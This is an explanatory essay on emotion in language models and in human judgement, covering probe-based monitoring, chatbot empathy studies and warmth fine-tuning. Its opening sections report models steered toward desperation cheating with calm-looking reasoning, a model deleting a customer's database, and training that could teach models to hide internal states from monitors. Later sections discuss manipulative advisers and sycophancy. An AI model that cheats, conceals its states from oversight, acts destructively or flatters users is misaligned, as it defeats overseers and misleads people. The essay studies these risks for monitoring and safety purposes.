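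The list task is the best argument for measuring the state directly. When the researchers added "desperate", the model's written reasoning stayed methodical all the way to the cheating solution. When they subtracted "calm", the model cheated just as often, but its output was in capitals and included a question about whether it was supposed to "CHEAT". Someone who looked only for emotional language would have caught only the second case. Because the researchers induced the desperation, the experiment cannot show how often it arises unseen in ordinary use.

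Anthropic used probes to measure emotion inside Mythos Preview, without steering, as the model answered 450 questions about its own circumstances, such as how it felt about a conversation ending. Another model rated the emotion expressed in the answers. The probe readings and the ratings agreed only moderately, with correlations ranging from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence. Some of the gap may come from emotions the model did not express, and some from errors in the probes or ratings. The limited agreement is a reason to use both measures, but it does not show which to trust when they differ.

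By June, Anthropic was using probes routinely during training. For most of Mythos 5's post-training, it ran probes for emotions, dishonesty and cheating on every transcript. An automated system sorted the transcripts with the highest readings, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. The "anxious" probe flagged a conversation in which the model, in its visible reasoning, accepted a furious writer's criticism as fair. But the tool that translates the model's internal activity described the writer as manipulative and abusive. Anthropic warns that this tool can invent things, so the example is suggestive at best. Striking examples also can't show how many bad transcripts the probes missed.

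False alarms are likely because the vectors respond to anybody's emotions. A model that is helping to write a thriller, or comforting a user who has received an eviction notice, may have a high "desperate" reading while doing nothing wrong. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 100,000 sessions, and an alarm catches 70 of those but also goes off in 2% of the others. The alarm would go off 2,068 times, and about one alarm in 30 would be real. People would have to read about 2% of the sessions to find 70% of the cheating. These numbers are invented, but they show why such an alarm is much better suited to choosing transcripts for review than to shutting a model down automatically.

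Missed warnings are more serious. Positive emotions preceded destructive actions in Mythos Preview, so an alarm for desperation might not go off when a relaxed model deletes a customer's database. Developers would have to establish which states precede which kinds of bad behaviour, and check again for each new model. They would also need probes for things that are not emotions, such as concealment. Emotion vectors make more sense as one instrument among several than as a general measure of whether a model is about to misbehave.

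### Training away the expression

A developer who does not want a model to sound desperate could penalise desperate wording during training. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that this may teach the model to hide the state. The penalty depends only on the text, so training can reduce it by changing the wording without changing the internal activity. The model would then behave as it did in the list task, cheating under pressure with no sign of this in its reasoning. The researchers also worry that a model trained to conceal one thing may learn to conceal others.

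The warning is a prediction, because the researchers did not test it by training a model to suppress emotion. Some of their findings make it plausible. The list task shows that a strong internal state need not appear in the text. They also found an internal representation of deflected emotion, as when a character appears calm in a situation that would normally make them angry. This suggests that the model has some concept of hiding an emotion, although it does not mean the model hides any of its own.

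Other evidence suggests that training can change the internal state along with the wording. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training. They found that post-training made vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active just before the model replied, and "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" less active. The model's answers changed in the same direction. When a user called it basically perfect, the pretrained version gave a flattered reply, whereas the post-trained version replied that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. The researchers think that post-training may have discouraged both gushing and hostility. If so, putting some pressure on emotional expression also changed the internal activity. Stronger or more direct pressure might still make expression and internal activity diverge.

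Training on the probes carries a similar risk. A model rewarded for low "desperate" readings could learn to represent desperation in a way the vector does not measure, and the developer would lose the probe as a warning sign. Anthropic says that it never used probe scores as a direct training signal for Mythos 5, although it sometimes fixed problems that the probes had revealed. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest intervening earlier, by giving the model more pretraining text about people who stay composed under pressure, though nobody knows yet how well that would work.

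The safest use of the readings may be to find their causes. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic sometimes used signs of negative emotion to find and correct badly framed tasks. Correcting a task that cannot be completed honestly removes the repeated failures that activate "desperate", without pressuring the model to sound calm. This only helps during training, though, because users will still give models impossible tasks.

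## What emotion contributes to judgement

When researchers steered a model towards desperation, it cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm. Emotion can also change people's judgements without their noticing, sometimes for the better. Whether it helps depends a good deal on where it came from.

### Relevant and carried-over emotion

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to lend her savings to a cousin who wants to open a restaurant. If she feels uneasy because something about the costs in his business plan looks wrong, her unease is relevant, since it comes from the matter she is deciding. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016), in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, call this integral affect. If she is uneasy because a lorry nearly hit her on the way home, the emotion is carried over from elsewhere, and they call it incidental affect.

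Relevant unease can inform her because a better plan would have worried her less. The unease from the near miss would be the same whatever was in the plan, so it isn't evidence about the loan. But the two feel much alike, and she can easily mistake one for the other.

Västfjäll and colleagues describe four roles of affect in judgement. It signals whether something is good or bad, directs people's attention, motivates them to act, and gives them a common scale for comparing unlike things. For example, a person can compare losing money with offending their family partly because they dread both.

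Even relevant emotions can mislead. People react strongly to a small chance of a vivid outcome, and only slightly more strongly when the chance grows. If the woman dreads bankruptcy, she may worry almost as much about a 2% risk as about a 20% one.

Moods carry over into unrelated judgements more easily than emotions do because their causes are less obvious. Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, suggest that anger may distort these judgements most after it has faded into irritability and the person no longer connects it with its cause.

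### Mood and life satisfaction

*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983) reports two experiments testing whether people use their current mood as evidence about their whole lives. In one, 61 students sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room. The researchers told some of them that the room had made earlier students tense and depressed, told others that it had made people elated, and told the rest nothing. Each student then described a happy or sad event from their life in detail and rated their satisfaction with life.

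Recalling a sad event had little effect on the ratings of students who could blame the room for their mood. This is evidence against a rival theory, that a sad mood lowers such ratings by bringing sad memories to mind. If that were the reason, students' beliefs about the room should not have mattered, since they had all just spent time on a memory. Beliefs about the room made no such difference to students who had described a happy event, perhaps because people feel less need to explain a good mood.

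In the other experiment, an interviewer telephoned students on the first sunny days of spring or several days into a rainy spell. She said nothing about the weather, asked about it in passing, or said that the study concerned weather and mood. When she did not mention the weather, satisfaction averaged 6.57 out of 10 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy ones, according to Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2015). The difference disappeared when she mentioned the weather.

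Later researchers could not find the effect of weather in much larger samples. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, reports that the effect was close to zero in an Australian survey with 90,000 observations, and that an American survey of a million respondents found none, even on unusually sunny or cloudy days. He also notes that the original gap of 1.7 points is larger than the gap between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed. Dolan (2025), in *Can sunshine make you happier*, reports that a Chinese study, which interviewed nearly 30,000 people between 2010 and 2018, did find slightly higher satisfaction on sunnier days.

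The original telephone study had 84 participants in six groups, about 14 in each. Given how much their scores varied, a measured gap of 1.7 points between two groups of that size is compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about 0.4 to 3 points. The study was too small to measure the effect precisely, and the larger surveys make even 0.4 look too high.

Schwarz objected that his study was about people mistaking the cause of their mood, and that the later surveys did not measure mood. Simonsohn agrees that the surveys do not refute the theory. They still weaken the case for it, because the telephone study was the realistic confirmation of a laboratory experiment with only about ten people per group. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency*, which tracked people through their daily lives, found that current feelings and satisfaction go together, but it cannot show which causes which. *The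 Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* successfully induced good and bad moods and found that people's answers about work, health and personality hardly changed. Those questions are more concrete than "How satisfied are you with your life?", so the answers may have been less susceptible to mood. Carried-over mood probably affects some vague judgements, but the 1983 figures are a poor guide to how much.

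### The gambling task

Other researchers have studied people who lack normal emotional signals. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players choose 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins money, but some also carry a loss, and nobody tells the players how the decks differ.

| Deck | Win per card | Losses | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $150 to $350 on about half the cards | −$250 |
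| B | $100 | $1,250 on one card in ten | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $25 to $75 on about half the cards | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250 on one card in ten | +$250 |

In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) measured players' skin conductance and stopped the game at intervals to ask what they had worked out. Before healthy players could say which decks were good, they had begun to favour those decks and to sweat slightly when about to choose from a bad one. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, never developed this sweating response. They kept choosing from the bad decks, even after some of them knew which those were.

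Antonio Damasio proposed, in his somatic marker hypothesis, that people learn bodily reactions to the outcomes of earlier choices, and that these reactions later help them decide by marking options as good or bad. Without these markers, a person may know the right answer and still not act on it.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players knew more than the original questions had revealed. They asked 20 students to rate each deck and estimate its wins and losses, from which they could calculate what the student should expect from a card:

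expected result = win − (losses in ten cards / 10) × average loss

A student with perfect knowledge would calculate that deck B loses an average of $25 per card (100 − (1/10) × 1,250 = −25). When students chose well, they could nearly always report enough to justify the choice, and they reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. Players' sweating before a choice might therefore result from what they already knew. It might also be a response to risk, because the bad decks have the biggest swings in payoff. In a version where the good decks had the biggest swings, players sweated more before choosing those.

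Maia and McClelland also suggested that the patients may have done poorly simply because they had trouble giving up a choice that used to pay. Deck B, one of the bad decks, pays out nine times before its first loss, so it looks excellent early on. Fellows and Farah tested this explanation by rearranging the cards so that the bad decks no longer started well. Patients with the same kind of damage then did about as well as healthy players.

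Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their theory concerns the step from knowing to doing, where the patients failed, and never depended on players' ignorance. They added that giving up a failing choice requires a stop signal, and that this signal is emotional. Maia and McClelland (2005) responded that the damaged area also connects directly to parts of the brain that select actions, so the stop signal need not travel through the body. They claimed only that no evidence required the hypothesis, not that they had disproved it.

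The result from the rearranged decks is the hardest to reconcile with Damasio's theory. If patients choose badly because they have no somatic markers, they should have done badly with those decks too. The evidence from healthy players is also weak. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) pooled 15 studies in *Sweating the small stuff* and found a correlation of 0.22 between sweating before a choice and success in the game, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The difference in sweating between good and bad decks was even smaller, and both figures are probably too high because journals prefer positive results.

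Healthy players are not especially good at the game either. Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens (2025), in *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, cite a review in which 13 of 17 studies found that people chose deck B as often as deck D. Losses are rare in both decks, and players seem to care more about how often they lose than how much. Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that emotion sometimes leads to bad decisions, and that patients without normal emotional reactions do better than healthy people on certain tasks. So emotion may well help people act on what they know, but these experiments do not show that good choices depend on it.

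### Emotions that fit their objects

An emotion can also be right or wrong about its object, whether or not it leads to a profitable choice. *Emotional privacy* (Prégent, 2026) explains that philosophers assess emotions for fittingness. For example, fear fits a charging bull but not a house spider. In Prégent's account of Aristotle, a courageous soldier should feel some fear as well as confidence, because without fear he would not fully appreciate the harm he may suffer, and he should run if the danger is overwhelming.

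On this view, emotions can reveal value. Farina writes in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that the philosopher Christine Tappolet treats emotions as perceptions of values. On a related view held by Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, as Yao (2024) summarises it, calling something disgusting means claiming that a suitably placed person has sufficient reason to feel disgust at it. The woman's unease might then show her that the loan is unwise before she can say why.

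The main objection is that emotions, unlike perceptions, need justification. It is irrational to fear a spider while knowing that it is harmless, but it is not irrational to see one line in an optical illusion as longer while knowing that the two are equal. If fear needs reasons to justify it, those reasons already show that something is dangerous, and the fear seems to add nothing.

A defender can answer that the emotion often comes first and makes people look for the reasons. The uneasy woman rereads the plan and discovers that her cousin has left out the rent. That is a real contribution, but a more modest one than perceiving value directly, because her unease gives her good reason to check the plan but is only weak evidence that the plan is bad.

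An emotion can also fit its object and be bad for the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* gives a similar example about desire. If wanting happiness made people less likely to get it, they would have a good reason to stop wanting it, but happiness would be no less desirable. Likewise, the dismissed man's anger may keep him awake and lose him a job reference. These are good reasons to calm down, but they don't show that his dismissal was fair.

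### Does good judgement require emotion?

People sometimes conclude from all this that a machine without emotions must judge badly. The argument runs as follows:

1. Good practical judgement means noticing what matters, weighing it and acting on the result.
2. In people, emotion does much of this work.
3. Nothing else can do it.
4. Machines have no emotions.
5. Therefore machines have bad practical judgement.

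Farina reports that Picard justified affective computing partly by the importance of emotion in reasoning and decisions. If people need emotion to decide well, a computer meant to decide well may need something similar. But this supports only some of what Picard wanted computers to do. The patients in the gambling experiments had difficulty with their own emotional signals, and the experiments did not test whether they could read other people's. At most, then, the patients are evidence for giving a computer functional emotions, not for making it recognise a user's anger or express sympathy.

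Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Premise 2 is plausible, although the gambling task supports it less well than it seemed to in 1997. Premise 3 is the weak point, because the patients show only what happens when a human brain loses a part it normally uses. It does not follow that a system that never relied on such a part would be impaired without it.

The argument is also valid only if "emotion" means the same thing throughout. If it means a state that directs attention and changes behaviour, premise 4 is doubtful, since some language models have functional emotions. If it means subjective experience, these experiments don't support premise 2, because none of them separates the feeling from the brain activity that goes with it.

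### The adviser that cares about nothing

Imagine an adviser that predicts everyone's feelings perfectly and cares about nothing. A woman asks it whether her father, who has dementia, should move into a care home. It predicts how each of them will feel over the next year, on a scale where positive numbers are pleasant:

| Choice | Father | Daughter | Total if both count equally | Total if the father counts double |
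|---|---|---|---|---|
| He moves | −4 | +6 | +2 | −2 |
| He stays | +1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Counting both people's feelings equally favours the move, while counting the father's double favours staying. The predicted feelings are the same in both cases, so they do not settle what the daughter should do unless someone also decides how much each person's feelings count.

The adviser could get round this by using the weighting it predicts the daughter would accept after thinking it over calmly. Its advice might then be as good as a devoted friend's, because it would rely on her concern for her father and would not need any of its own. This is a counterexample to premise 3, at least for advice, since somebody has to care about the outcome but the adviser does not have to.

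Some questions would remain difficult even if the adviser cared. The father might be happiest if everyone told him that his dead wife was at the shops. The adviser could predict his contentment and his daughter's discomfort at lying to him, but thoughtful people disagree about whether the lie is wrong, even when they love the same parent.

An adviser's indifference is more dangerous when someone other than the person it advises chooses its goal. If the care home pays the adviser for each new resident, the adviser can use the same perfect predictions to decide which of the daughter's fears to encourage and when to soothe her guilt. A friend who cared about her would refuse to do this, and so might a machine firmly enough committed to her interests, whether or not it felt anything. The adviser's lack of concern is therefore a reason to doubt its loyalty, but only a weak reason to doubt its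 competence.

### How another party can change a judgement

The woman with the cousin could be influenced in several ways, which a rough model makes easier to compare. Positive numbers favour lending the money and negative ones favour refusing:

judgement = facts + relevant feeling + (1 − d) × carried-over feeling

decision = (1 − t) × judgement + t × advice

Here d is the share of the carried-over feeling that she recognises and discounts, and t is how far she relies on the adviser instead of herself. Feelings do not always add up in this way. Västfjäll and colleagues describe shoppers who rated an excellent bed higher on its own than when it was paired with a fairly good chest, which suggests that people sometimes average their feelings instead of adding them.

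Suppose the facts slightly favour the loan (+1), her unease about the plan counts against it (−3), and she has no carried-over feeling and no adviser. Her decision is −2, so she refuses. An adviser who wants her to lend can change that in four ways:

| Route | What changes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Calming | Her unease falls from −3 to 0 | +1 |
| Arousing | Excitement about the restaurant raises the relevant feeling from −3 to +1 | +2 |
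| Misattributed feeling | Flattery puts her in a good mood (+4), which she takes for confidence in the plan | +2 |
| Trust won by seeming to care | She gives half the weight to advice of +6 | +2 |

Calming her improves her judgement if her unease came from the lorry, but harms it if the unease was her only clue to the missing rent. An adviser that can detect her unease but not its cause cannot tell whether calming her will help or harm her judgement. Whether chatbots do calm people is a separate empirical question.

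*Arousing* an emotion can be just as legitimate. A photograph of a starving child may give a donor a better grasp of what a famine means than a statistic does, and a smoker may need to be more frightened than he is. Arousing an emotion distorts judgement when the emotion is out of proportion to the facts, as when a salesman dwells on a burglary that is very unlikely to happen.

*Misattributed feeling* is harder to defend, because it influences judgement only while the person is wrong about its cause. The adviser can also cause the opposite mistake by telling the woman that she is "just tired", which may lead her to dismiss a well-founded worry as a carried-over one. The remedy in the 1983 experiments was to draw attention to the source of the mood, and Västfjäll and colleagues cite a study in which asking people to name their specific emotion had a similar effect. But they also report that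 people can overcorrect, and that chronically anxious people kept relying on their mood after learning where it came from.

When a woman is deciding whether to take out a loan for a restaurant, a chatbot adviser that wins her trust by seeming to care doesn't change her own feelings about the loan, but it makes them count for less in her decision. Among people, signs of caring are reasonable evidence of good intentions because keeping them up for years takes time and effort. A chatbot can produce the same words for every user with almost no effort, so they are much weaker evidence. Even sincere concern would not show that the adviser understands restaurants.

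Farina distinguishes ordinary influence from manipulation by whether people can know the reasons behind it. When someone asks a friend for encouragement and the friend texts an invitation to go running, the influence is open. Iago's influence on Othello is manipulation because Othello cannot see why Iago is making him jealous. Farina argues that an AI system able to manipulate people this way would interfere with their practical deliberation, and so with their autonomy, because emotion is part of how people check their choices against their values.

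Farina assumes that future systems will recognise emotions accurately, which current ones often fail to do. Some manipulation doesn't require this ability. A company could test a thousand opening messages on its customers and keep whichever one led to the most loans, without its software identifying any emotion. Farina follows the philosopher Michael Klenk in holding that carelessness is enough for manipulation, so a company that never asked why the chosen message worked could still be manipulating its customers, even if nobody there intended harm.

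## Empathic responses and calmer decisions

Psychologists usually divide empathy into three parts: understanding what another person feels, sharing the feeling, and caring enough to want to help. They often call these cognitive, affective and motivational empathy. Not everyone uses the word this way. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," the psychologist Mark Davis says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*.

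### What a written reply can show

Text is better evidence of understanding than of feeling or caring. If the dismissed man tells a chatbot that his manager broke the news in front of the whole team, and it replies that the audience was the worst part, he can check that against his own experience. He has no such check for "I feel your pain", because the chatbot could write those words with or without feeling anything. Caring is somewhere in between, because actions can support a claim to care, but a chatbot cannot come round at midnight as a friend can.

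The empathy researcher Anat Perry told Nautilus that chatbots can express the cognitive and motivational parts of empathy but not the affective part, which comes from real experience. Readers' ratings roughly matched this division in two experiments, with 641 and 500 participants, in which Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) compared relationship advice by people and by language models. Readers consistently rated the models' advice higher for cognitive and motivational empathy, but did not consistently do so for emotional empathy.

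McStay and Bakir make a different distinction, between weak and strong empathy. Weak empathy is the ability to sense and profile people's emotional states and interact with them at scale. Strong empathy means sharing feelings, standing by the other person and taking moral responsibility for them. They think that AI excels at weak empathy and lacks strong empathy altogether. The first claim overstates AI's ability, since systems often misread voices and faces.

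Their distinction adds responsibility, which is missing from the psychologists' three parts. A friend who tells the man to send his furious email may have to face him if he loses a reference because of it. McStay and Bakir worry that weak empathy can look like strong empathy, so that users assume somebody is accountable for the kind words. McStay chairs a working group at the engineering body IEEE that is writing a technical standard for such systems. Among other risks, the standard covers the possibility that a system may serve somebody other than its user.

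### Ratings and choices

People tend to rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones but, given the choice, would rather hear from a human. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) call this the "AI empathy choice paradox" in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In the first three of their four studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", then read and rated a reply that actually came from that source.

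In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each. The researchers then obtained replies to up to two of these situations, one from each source the participant had chosen, and participants came back to rate the replies.

| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | How often people chose a human | AI's lead in rated empathy, in points on a seven-point scale |
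|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (all ratings combined) |
| 2 | 196 students | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | Writers picked for their empathy, and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 online | Other online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 |

Participants had a modest preference for humans. In the first study, they chose the human deck about 11 times in 20, and a quarter of them chose AI most of the time. The AI's lead in ratings depends heavily on who wrote the human replies. It was more than 0.8 points over the research assistants and only about 0.2 over the selected writers. AI replies also made people feel more heard, by similar margins.

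The two findings are compatible, because people chose a source before they saw the reply. Someone may prefer a person's note even if it is clumsier than a program's. The humans in these studies were strangers, so loyalty to a friend does not explain the preference. Wenger and colleagues suggest that it may be part of a wider aversion to algorithms, which also affects advice about dating and moral dilemmas.

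A weakness of these ratings, however, is that participants read an AI reply only when they had chosen one. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes experiments in which participants recalled an emotional experience and chose a chatbot or a human listener. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text chat, regardless of their choice. The AI's support was better only when people had chosen it, although even an unwanted chat shifted their preferences. An employer that replaces its counsellors with a chatbot should therefore not expect staff to respond as warmly as Wenger's volunteers did.

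Knowing that a reply comes from AI also makes it seem less empathic. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues gave all participants replies written by language models but labelled some as human. People rated the "human" replies higher, unless they suspected that AI had helped to write them. The label mattered more for replies that emphasised sharing and caring than for those that only showed understanding. According to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get an AI one immediately.

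Telling people that an AI wrote a reply does not always remove the advantage of its wording. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared replies to other people's experiences. These participants rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which was which.

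*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reviews eight studies that measured empathy, nearly all of which found AI replies at least as empathic as doctors'. In the best known, from 2023, clinicians compared answers to 195 questions from an online forum and judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathic, against 4.6% of the doctors'. Doctors have little reason to write at length to strangers on a forum, so the gap reflects how they answer forum questions more than how they treat patients in person.

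AI's empathic replies may succeed partly because they follow a formula. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, sorted the language of empathic replies into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what the person said and validating their feelings. They suggest that the models have learned a well-liked template and use it consistently. A template can comfort someone who meets it once, but it might become less comforting over many conversations, an effect that ratings of single replies cannot measure.

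### Easing anger and fear

Ratings of empathy do not measure whether anyone feels better. In July 2026 the press reported that chatbots can be better than people at easing anger and fear, based on a paper in the journal *Emotion*. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) summarises the paper, whose five studies had 1,233 participants and used messages from ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each of these models now has several successors.

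For comparison, other participants wrote supportive messages about everyday situations, such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. Recipients were not told who had written each message, though many guessed correctly. For anger and fear, they found the AI messages more supportive and felt calmer or happier after reading them. For sadness, the AI and human messages worked equally well.

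An earlier version of the paper, *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, reports how much people's emotions improved and how supportive the message seemed. Its main comparison had 309 participants. Neither that version's abstract nor the university's announcement reports any follow-up, so the findings concern immediate relief. They also don't show how a chatbot compares with a counsellor or a close friend, since the human messages came from ordinary people writing to strangers.

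The researchers then looked at why the AI messages worked. In a test with 196 people, adding or removing an acknowledgement of the recipient's feelings made no difference. In another with 188 people, messages helped when they gave specific advice, such as a breathing technique or a step-by-step way to see the situation differently, whether a person or a model had written them.

Other studies complicate that explanation. Medical Xpress (2024) reported an experiment in which AI replies raised hope and reduced distress while avoiding practical suggestions that might overwhelm people. A breathing exercise is much less demanding than a plan for repairing a marriage, so both results could be right. Acknowledging feelings may also matter more when people know they are talking to a machine. *Managing Anger* (2026) tested AI help with cognitive reappraisal, which means reinterpreting a situation to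 change how it feels. According to the UCLA Anderson Review's *AI Chatbots That Lead With Empathy Can Help Manage Workplace Anger*, people resisted such help less when the chatbot acknowledged their anger first. Validation might therefore make people willing to try the advice even if it does little to calm them directly.

Language models seem to be good at reappraisal. *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing*, a project with 3,740 participants, found that GPT-4 outperformed trained people at reframing invented situations. The researchers then offered people incentives to test whether a lack of effort explained the difference, and concluded that it came from skill instead.

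In another study, described by PsyPost, participants who vented about their own complaints to a chatbot felt less anger and frustration than those who wrote in a journal. Together, these experiments make it likely that a chatbot can slightly reduce anger for a while, but they provide much less evidence about rage that has lasted for weeks.

### From a calmer mood to a better decision

The case that such help improves judgement has four steps:

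1. Strong emotion narrows a person's attention, so they overlook things that matter.
2. An empathic reply reduces the emotion.
3. The person's attention widens again.
4. They then make a better decision.

These experiments tested only step 2. Step 1 is plausible, but narrow attention does harm only if it settles on the wrong thing, and a relevant emotion can direct it to the right one. Steps 3 and 4 are assumptions. The Manchester study measured mood and perceived support, the journaling study measured mood, and the experiments with five-minute chats measured what people thought of their partner. None of them reports testing how well participants made decisions afterwards.

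Calming people does not improve their decisions if it affects good and bad ones alike. Suppose 200 angry employees are each about to send a formal complaint, and 100 of the complaints are justified. The right decision is to send a justified complaint and drop an unjustified one. These numbers are invented:

| What happens first | Justified complaints sent | Unjustified complaints sent | Right decisions out of 200 |
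|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| A chat that only calms people | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A chat that also helps them examine the complaint | 75 | 30 | 145 |

A chat that only calms people makes everyone feel better but leaves the number of right decisions unchanged. If 150 of the 200 complaints were justified, the same calming would reduce the number of right decisions from 130 to 100. A company that offered its staff a soothing chatbot might see fewer complaints and happier employees, and conclude that the chatbot had helped them decide more sensibly.

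The method of calming matters too. A breathing exercise slows the dismissed man down without changing his view of what happened, whereas reappraisal changes that view. The project on GPT-4 defines reappraisal as choosing a framing that makes the situation less emotionally intense. The most soothing framing may not be true. "Your manager was probably under pressure from head office" might calm him even if head office had nothing to do with it.

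The philosopher Alba Curry makes a related objection in the University of Leeds' *Conversational AI's empathetic responses are 'deeply morally problematic', AHC philosopher argues*. She argues that a system cannot foresee the consequences of soothing or aggravating an emotion if it does not understand whether the emotion is reasonable. Models that do well on tests of emotional understanding may understand more than she assumes, but they usually have only the user's account of events.

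Asking users questions would help, but some models rarely do. *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures* analysed how three leading models replied to simulated users. Nearly every reply validated the user's experience and two thirds explained why the emotion had arisen, but only about a third invited users to reflect on it. Claude invited reflection in roughly two thirds of its replies, and Gemini in fewer than one in ten. Gemini was also more likely to name emotions that the user had not mentioned, and a user who is told he feels "betrayed" may start looking for someone who betrayed him.

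A proper trial would recruit people who are angry about a real decision they have not yet made. It would randomly assign them to an empathic chat, an equally informative chat in a neutral tone, or the same length of time alone. The last group is essential because anger often fades without help. Independent judges who had heard both sides would then assess the decisions, and researchers would ask participants about their decisions again some weeks later. The trial would need plenty of people whose anger was justified, since they have the most to lose from being soothed.

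Until someone runs such a trial, the best argument for an empathic chatbot is that it is available late at night. People may be willing to wait a week for a human's sympathy, but the man wants to send his email tonight. Even if the conversation only delays him until morning, he can then reread the draft, call a friend or find out whether he has a legal claim. That benefit depends more on the delay than on the empathy, and it is lost if the chatbot helps him finish the email quickly.

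### Empathy without feeling

Critics argue that AI empathy deceives people and, separately, that it is worth less than human empathy. Perry thinks that a chatbot that claims to share someone's pain is "just faking it". Wenger and colleagues also assume that AI has no emotional experience, and so cannot share a feeling or genuinely wish to help. That goes further than the evidence, since nobody has settled whether such systems feel anything. But a chatbot still shouldn't say "I feel your pain", because neither it nor its developer can back up the claim.

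Defenders reply that recipients benefit and know where the words come from. Wenger and colleagues present the recipient's side of the argument, that what matters is whether people feel cared for and comforted, and that a chatbot can offer this to anyone at any hour without getting tired. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says that researchers should take people at their word when they find AI empathy valuable. Wenger adds that it may be most valuable when no human is available, since it then replaces nobody.

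This is a strong reply to the charge of deception where the source is clear, as it was in the Penn State studies. Yet people can know they are talking to a program and still misunderstand it. Participants in all four studies thought more effort had gone into the AI replies than the human ones. They may only have meant that the replies read as if someone had worked hard on them. If they meant it literally, they misunderstood the AI despite the disclosure. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), whose six studies had 3,341 participants, likewise argue that people's expectations about whether AI can feel shape how they experience its support.

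Much of the deception is avoidable. A reply such as "Being told in front of everyone sounds humiliating" shows understanding without claiming a feeling. A developer could keep sentences of that kind and drop the ones about sharing pain. The results of Rubin and colleagues suggest that this would sacrifice little, because replies about sharing and caring lose the most value when people know they come from AI.

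The claim that AI empathy is worth less is harder to answer. Perry argues that human empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort, which shows the recipient that they matter to somebody. The Penn State results partly support her. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with an extra 1.00 point of rated empathy for human replies but only 0.59 for AI replies, so effort seems to mean more when it comes from a person. However, participants did not think the human writers had made much effort, and a perfunctory reply from a tired friend may not comfort anyone.

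Sarah Walker, one of the researchers on the Manchester study, points out that a friend can also keep someone company, which a message cannot do. When people suggest a walk to a friend in distress, she says, "We don't just suggest the walk, we go on it." The friend also knows things the man left out of his account, and will still be around when the manager replies. A chatbot's comfort can be worth having without any of this, much as a book can comfort someone its author never met. But the defenders' evidence is about how people feel after reading a reply, and it does not rebut Curry's point that a dialogue system cannot be held accountable for what they do next. The company that runs the chatbot can be held accountable if the law requires it or its customers demand it.

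## Training for warmth and its cost in accuracy

Fine-tuning a chatbot to sound friendlier can make it less accurate, though companies that do this so it can comfort people often assume that only its style will change. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this assumption on five language models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, and all five made more mistakes on average after the training. Later work confirms that such training can reduce accuracy, but one group of researchers blames the training data instead of the warmth.

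### How the researchers made the models warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as how much its output leads users to infer good intentions, by seeming trustworthy, friendly and sociable. Because the definition concerns users' impressions, a model can be warm without caring about anyone.

The researchers started with about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to ShareGPT, a public collection. They sampled equally from six kinds of request, including factual questions, advice and code, to get 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite every reply as if it came from the user's closest and most supportive friend. The researchers told it to keep all the facts and add little length, but also to validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and say "we". The full instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher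 (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

The researchers fine-tuned five models from 2024 on the rewritten replies: Llama-3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5 32B and GPT-4o. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes.

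To measure warmth they used a score called SocioT Warmth. It relies on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to calculate how much more likely a text is after "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". In simplified form:

warmth = log P(text | warm opening) − log P(text | cold opening)

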